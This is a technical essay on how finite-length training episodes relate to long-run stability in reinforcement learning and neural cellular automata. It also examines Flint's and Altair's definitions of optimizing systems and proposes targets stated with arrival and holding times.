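Two closed loops, x′ = 1.001x and x′ = 0.999x, each receive a reward of 1 − x² per step. In a 200-step episode from x = 0.01, x grows to 0.0122 in the first loop and shrinks to 0.0082 in the second. The returns are 199.975 and 199.984, a difference of 0.004%. If each reward also contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take roughly 250,000 episodes with each policy to tell the average returns apart. Over 10,000 steps, however, x grows by a factor of about 22,000 in the first loop, reaching 219, and falls below one millionth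 in the second.

### What narrows the gap

Recording the state helps, because the two loops' final errors differ by half even though their returns hardly differ. Varying the starting state also helps. If both loops start at x = 1, their returns are about −46 and 35, so a single episode is enough to tell them apart. But tests from random starts can miss a small trap. If 300 random starts all succeed, up to about 1% of starts could still fail, at the 95% confidence level.

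Another test is to disturb the system during an episode. If the agent has no memory, a push only moves the system to another state, and the episode continues as if it had started there. But a push can produce combinations of state and memory that no reset would if the agent has memory.

A finite check can also support a conclusion about all later times. A region is invariant if the closed-loop map sends every state in it to a state in it, so a trajectory that enters the region never leaves. In the scalar loop x′ = 0.382x, the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is invariant, and the state enters it from x = 1 in three steps. The interval remains invariant even if a disturbance shifts the state by up to 0.06 at every step.

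If a map sends a closed region into itself and brings every two states in it closer together by at least a fixed percentage, it is a contraction, and all trajectories in the region converge to a single fixed point. This also holds if the states get closer over a fixed number of steps but not at every step. The robot whose deviation could double in one step, but fell to at most 63% of its size in five, must therefore converge. A time-indexed policy would use different maps for the next five steps, so the same measurement would not show whether it converges.

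These arguments require a fixed map and a check of the whole region, which is hard to do by sampling. Training could aim for a version for whole episodes, in which every T-step episode that starts in a set S also ends in S. The next T steps then start in S too, so the agent returns to S every T steps forever. The corridor robot fails this condition because its episodes start in cell 0 and end in cell 50. Training can address this by estimating what would follow the end of an episode or by starting new episodes where earlier ones ended.

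### Bootstrapping at time limits

Pardo and colleagues take the first approach, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. Let v be the agent's current estimate of future reward. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target y:

- y = r, if the environment ended the episode, for example because the robot fell
- y = r + γv(s′) otherwise, including when the time limit stopped the episode

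Many implementations use y = r in both cases, which treats a timeout as a fall. A state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. With 200-step episodes, using y = r at timeouts leaves future rewards out of one update in 200, and the estimate settles at about 67. With the rule above, it settles at 100 for any episode length.

The rule propagates value over more steps than an episode contains. In the small grid with two goals, the agent learned to head for the larger reward from every cell, even though episodes lasted only three steps. When the task itself ended after three steps, propagating value this way was an error.

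On Hopper and a two-legged walker, agents trained this way clearly outscored ordinary PPO in test runs of up to a million steps. However, the plotted score is a discounted sum with γ = 0.99, which gives everything after the first 1,000 steps 0.004% of the weight, so a fall at step 2,000 would hardly change it. The evidence for a lasting gait is therefore the report that Hopper kept hopping for the full million steps.

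A third task has no final state. A ball pushes a cube to a target, which then moves to a new random position. The agent trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, and was tested for 1,000 steps at a time. It reached far more targets with bootstrapping than without it.

The method also makes stored experience more useful. Many algorithms learn from a buffer of past steps, but how often a state coincides with a timeout depends on how the agent was behaving when those steps were recorded, so old steps can mislead it. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, larger buffers slowed learning badly when the algorithm treated timeouts as endings, but buffer size made almost no difference when it bootstrapped at timeouts.

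Bootstrapping relies on the estimate v(s′), which may be unreliable. The corridor robot never acts in cell 50, so it has no data on what follows, and a network's estimate there is a guess. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs reliable predictions. They recommend varying the starting states, because an agent that always starts in the same place may not be able to explore everything before time runs out. The estimate is easier to learn in Hopper, because the robot's posture at a timeout also occurs in the middle of other strides, where the algorithm can observe what comes next. Bootstrapping changes the objective from T steps to an unlimited run, but they still had to run the robot to find out whether it had learned to keep going.

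### Patterns that outlive their training

The second approach, starting where earlier runs ended, comes from work on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all use the same rule to compute their next state from their own state and their neighbours'. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, trained such networks to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single seed cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and mark whether it is alive, and the rest are hidden working values. The grid has no separate agent and environment, but the same rule applies at every step, with some randomness in which cells update, so we can ask about its attractors.

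In their first experiment, the training loss compared the picture with the target after a random number of steps and did not depend on what happened later. When they ran the trained automata for longer, some patterns died out, some kept growing and some stayed almost stable.

Training on much longer runs would have taken too much memory, because the standard method has to store every intermediate step. Instead they kept a pool of 1,024 grids, all seeds at first. In each round, the program draws a batch from the pool, replaces the worst grid with a fresh seed, runs the batch for the usual number of steps, adjusts the network and returns the results to the pool. The network therefore has to maintain or repair patterns that it grew in earlier rounds, as well as grow new ones.

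*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) gives typical figures of 10,000 rounds, each running 8 grids for 64 to 96 steps. Each place in the pool then takes part in about 78 rounds, or roughly 6,000 steps, although fresh seeds interrupt many of these runs. Each update covers at most 96 steps. The program actually runs the later steps instead of relying on an estimate of what happens in them, as bootstrapping does. This requires a way to restart from any saved state, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible with a physical robot.

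Mordvintsev and colleagues then erased random circles from some of the grids before each round, to widen the basin of the target picture. Automata trained this way recovered much better from damage, including rectangular cuts that were not used in training. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review with its own software, includes both the pool and the damaged samples in its standard training tools.

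Researchers often called the resulting patterns attractors because they still looked right after a long run. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, examined the full state instead. They trained three automata to maintain a green gecko, using the pool and damage, and removed the randomness from the updates. In one automaton, the gecko was complete after 60 steps, but the state took about 1,000 steps to settle. None of the three reached a fixed point, and all kept oscillating by very small amounts. In the two followed for 60,000 steps, the oscillation showed no clear decline.

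The largest Lyapunov exponents computed for these two automata were slightly negative. Kvalsund and Stovold think numerical error is the likely cause, because they expect a lasting oscillation to have an exponent of zero. That is true in continuous time, but a system with discrete steps can have a permanent cycle with only negative exponents. The crude thermostat, for example, cycles through 32 temperatures forever, even though small differences shrink by 10% at every step. The negative values may therefore be correct.

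After small disturbances, the automata returned to their original oscillation. After large ones, the gecko picture always came back, even though two of the automata sometimes settled into a different oscillation. In one automaton, the new oscillation was centred 0.6 units from the original, compared with 0.0009 units for a run that returned to the original. Kvalsund and Stovold followed these runs for 1,500 steps and left open whether the new oscillation is a separate attractor.

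A test can change the environment as well as the length of the run. Stovold (2025), in *Identity Increases Stability in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained patterns in isolation, then grew two of them close together for 1,000 steps and measured how far they departed from an ideal result. A pattern that persists on an empty grid may not persist beside a neighbour, because the neighbour changes the closed-loop dynamics.

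### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

For many purposes, it matters only that the grid shows a gecko, whichever oscillation produces it. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization in terms of such sets of acceptable states. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small target set from any start in a larger basin, even when disturbed. The system includes the part that acts and the part it acts on. For example, builders, their materials and the building site form one system, and if someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day.

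His simplest example is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly moves it downhill on (x² − 2)², using

x′ = x − 0.004x(x² − 2)

If we overwrite x while the program is running, later steps correct the error. Flint takes the basin to be every number the variable can hold, but the basin of his one-line rule is smaller. Starting values between 0 and about 15.8 lead to √2, while −1 leads to −√2. A run that starts at 0 stops at once, and the estimate grows without limit if it starts above about 22.4 or below about −22.4.

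Flint regards optimizing systems as very close to dynamical systems with attractors, which are defined over infinite time. He notes that any machine in a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays, so strictly speaking there would be no optimizing systems at all. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring only that the system "tends towards a target configuration set up to time T". The second option removes the need for infinite time, but it does not specify when the system must arrive or how long it must stay.

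Both versions can apply to a stationary policy. A thermostat brings the room back to 18 degrees after someone opens a window, and it would do the same next year if nothing else changed.

A time-indexed policy can satisfy only the version with a time limit. The optimal five-step scalar controller brings every state between −1 and 1 to within 0.154 of zero. But a push of 0.1 changes the final state by 0.015 if it comes with five steps left and by 0.2 if it comes with one step left, so "despite disturbances" is not well defined until we specify when they occur.

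Some processes finish once and stop. Flint's program ends when the slope is nearly zero, which takes about 1,300 steps from x = 1. The program meets the definition while it runs, but after it stops, nothing restores the answer if we overwrite it.

### Objections to the definition

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected to the definition's dependence on time. A program can minimise a function in a single pass, by solving an equation, without holding an estimate that improves. Another reader replied that the computer's memory moves from arbitrary contents to the right answer, so the program does qualify. This reading makes the definition very broad because, as the first reader pointed out, any program that writes a fixed output would also qualify.

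Another reader asked what "towards" means. Either the system must reach the target set, or we need a measure of distance to it. A related worry was that a system could tend towards its target forever without arriving. Stating an arrival time removes this problem.

A third objection was that some goals, such as travelling as fast as possible, have no target set. One could instead rank the states and require the system to keep rising in the ranking. Flint answered that any system looks like an optimizing system under some ranking, and that a ranking makes it harder to define recovery from a disturbance. The objection still applies to the hopping robot, which gets more reward the farther it travels.

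Readers also noticed that the result depends on how we draw the system's boundaries. If we add variables that the system always resets to zero, the basin grows while the target set stays the same size, so the system seems more powerful. A satellite with correction rockets holds its orbit if we count the rockets as part of it, but tends towards a crash on Earth if we count them as a disturbance.

A review published with the essay calls the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system still converges if a push leaves it inside the basin. This is true of a single push to a stationary system with unlimited time, but not of pushes that never stop or of the five-step controller, which may have no time left to recover. In the loop x′ = 0.382x, for example, a steady push of 0.1 per step moves the resting point from 0 to 0.16. The review mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning.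 It argues that an agent must be able to steer many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in.

### Measuring progress over a stated time

In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes measures defined over a time span. He assumes a ranking of the states and a probability for each. A state scores one bit for every halving of the probability of finding a state at least as good. Relative optimization is the number of bits a trajectory gains over a given time, and optimization power is the number it gains per unit of time.

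If we rank the scalar controller's states by closeness to zero and spread the probability evenly between −1 and 1, the five steps from x = 1 gain 1.4, 1.3, 1, 0 and −1 bits, for a total of 2.7. Power falls as the deadline approaches, which the total alone would not show.

Altair also compares a trajectory's gain with the average gain over a set of starting states. The controller gains 2.7 bits from every start, so it scores zero against its own average. The comparison becomes informative if the set includes starts without a working controller, because the uncontrolled state doubles at each step and loses 5 bits over five steps.

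To measure robustness, Altair would change one part of the starting state at a time and rerun the system for the same period. He suggests trying this in Conway's Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, on a glider gun, which is a pattern that keeps producing small moving patterns called gliders. Each run would start with a different cell flipped and last 1,000 generations, and one would then count the gliders. He had not yet tried this, but expected most flips to destroy the output or leave it unchanged.

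*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* applies Flint's ideas to the same automaton. It discusses the "eater", a pattern that absorbs an arriving glider and restores itself. A commenter pointed out that an eater survives only gliders on a particular diagonal, not everything that approaches from the right direction, so claims of robustness need to be precise about what a pattern can survive.

Altair's measures depend heavily on how states are ranked. In a comment on his *draft introduction to optimization*, he concedes that one could watch any trajectory and then declare that each state ranks higher than the last. A useful ranking therefore has to be chosen before the run. Dovetail, a research group whose terminology matches Altair's, accepts in *Defining optimization* that simple attractors count as optimizers, though boring ones. It treats agents as the more interesting kind.

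### Stating a target with a time limit

We can combine these ideas in a statement that does not mention infinity:

The system enters the target set within *a* steps and then stays there for at least *b* steps, from every state in the starting set and despite any of the listed disturbances.

Here a is the arrival time and b is the holding time. For a time-indexed policy, the statement must also include the number of steps remaining at the start. If the system is random, the statement must include a probability. Noise may eventually carry a system out of every basin, and *Defining optimization* remarks that optimization is in a sense impossible when all trajectories spread out over the whole state space. A system can still stay near its target for a million steps with 99% probability.

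The statement is weaker than a claim about an attractor, but for a stationary policy it can imply that the target set is invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it after entering. This holds if the target set lies inside the starting set and b is at least 1, because every state in the target set then leads to a state in the same set.

Starting tests from states across the whole target set can expose slow drift that short tests started near its center miss. Suppose the state follows x′ = 1.001x and the target set is every state within 0.02 of zero. From any start within 0.01 of zero, the state stays in the target set for at least 693 steps, so every 200-step test succeeds. If the starts are spread evenly over the whole target set, 18% of them lead out of it within 200 steps.

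For the Last Moment problem and Hopper, we get the following, with no disturbances and with the fall threshold of 0.7 metres that Pardo and colleagues used:

| Agent | Starting set | Target set | Arrival time | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for T = 300 | A | A | 0 | 299 steps |
| Optimal for T = 300 | A | B | 300 | 0 steps before the episode ends |
| Always stays | A | A | 0 | unlimited |
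| Diving Hopper | usual starts | above 0.7 metres | 0 | about 300 steps |
| Hopper trained with bootstrapping | usual starts | above 0.7 metres | 0 | at least a million steps |

The two agents in the Last Moment problem satisfy the same statement about A for up to 299 steps and differ only at step 300. Two statements are true of the optimal agent, one about A and one about B, and neither is *the* target. Staying in A is also a weak kind of target, because each agent starts there and would never return if something knocked it into B. Flint excludes a bottle cap from his definition for the same reason, since it keeps water in a bottle but would not bring spilled water back.

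It is hard to tell the diving Hopper from the durable one with a holding time of 250 steps, but a holding time of 1,000 would separate them. To test the diver for that long, we would first have to decide what its clock should read after step 300. If the target were instead a certain distance by step 300, with no holding time, the dive would count as a success. Pardo and colleagues did not report pushing the robot in mid-stride, so we cannot tell, even from a million steps of hopping, which disturbances belong on the durable Hopper's list.
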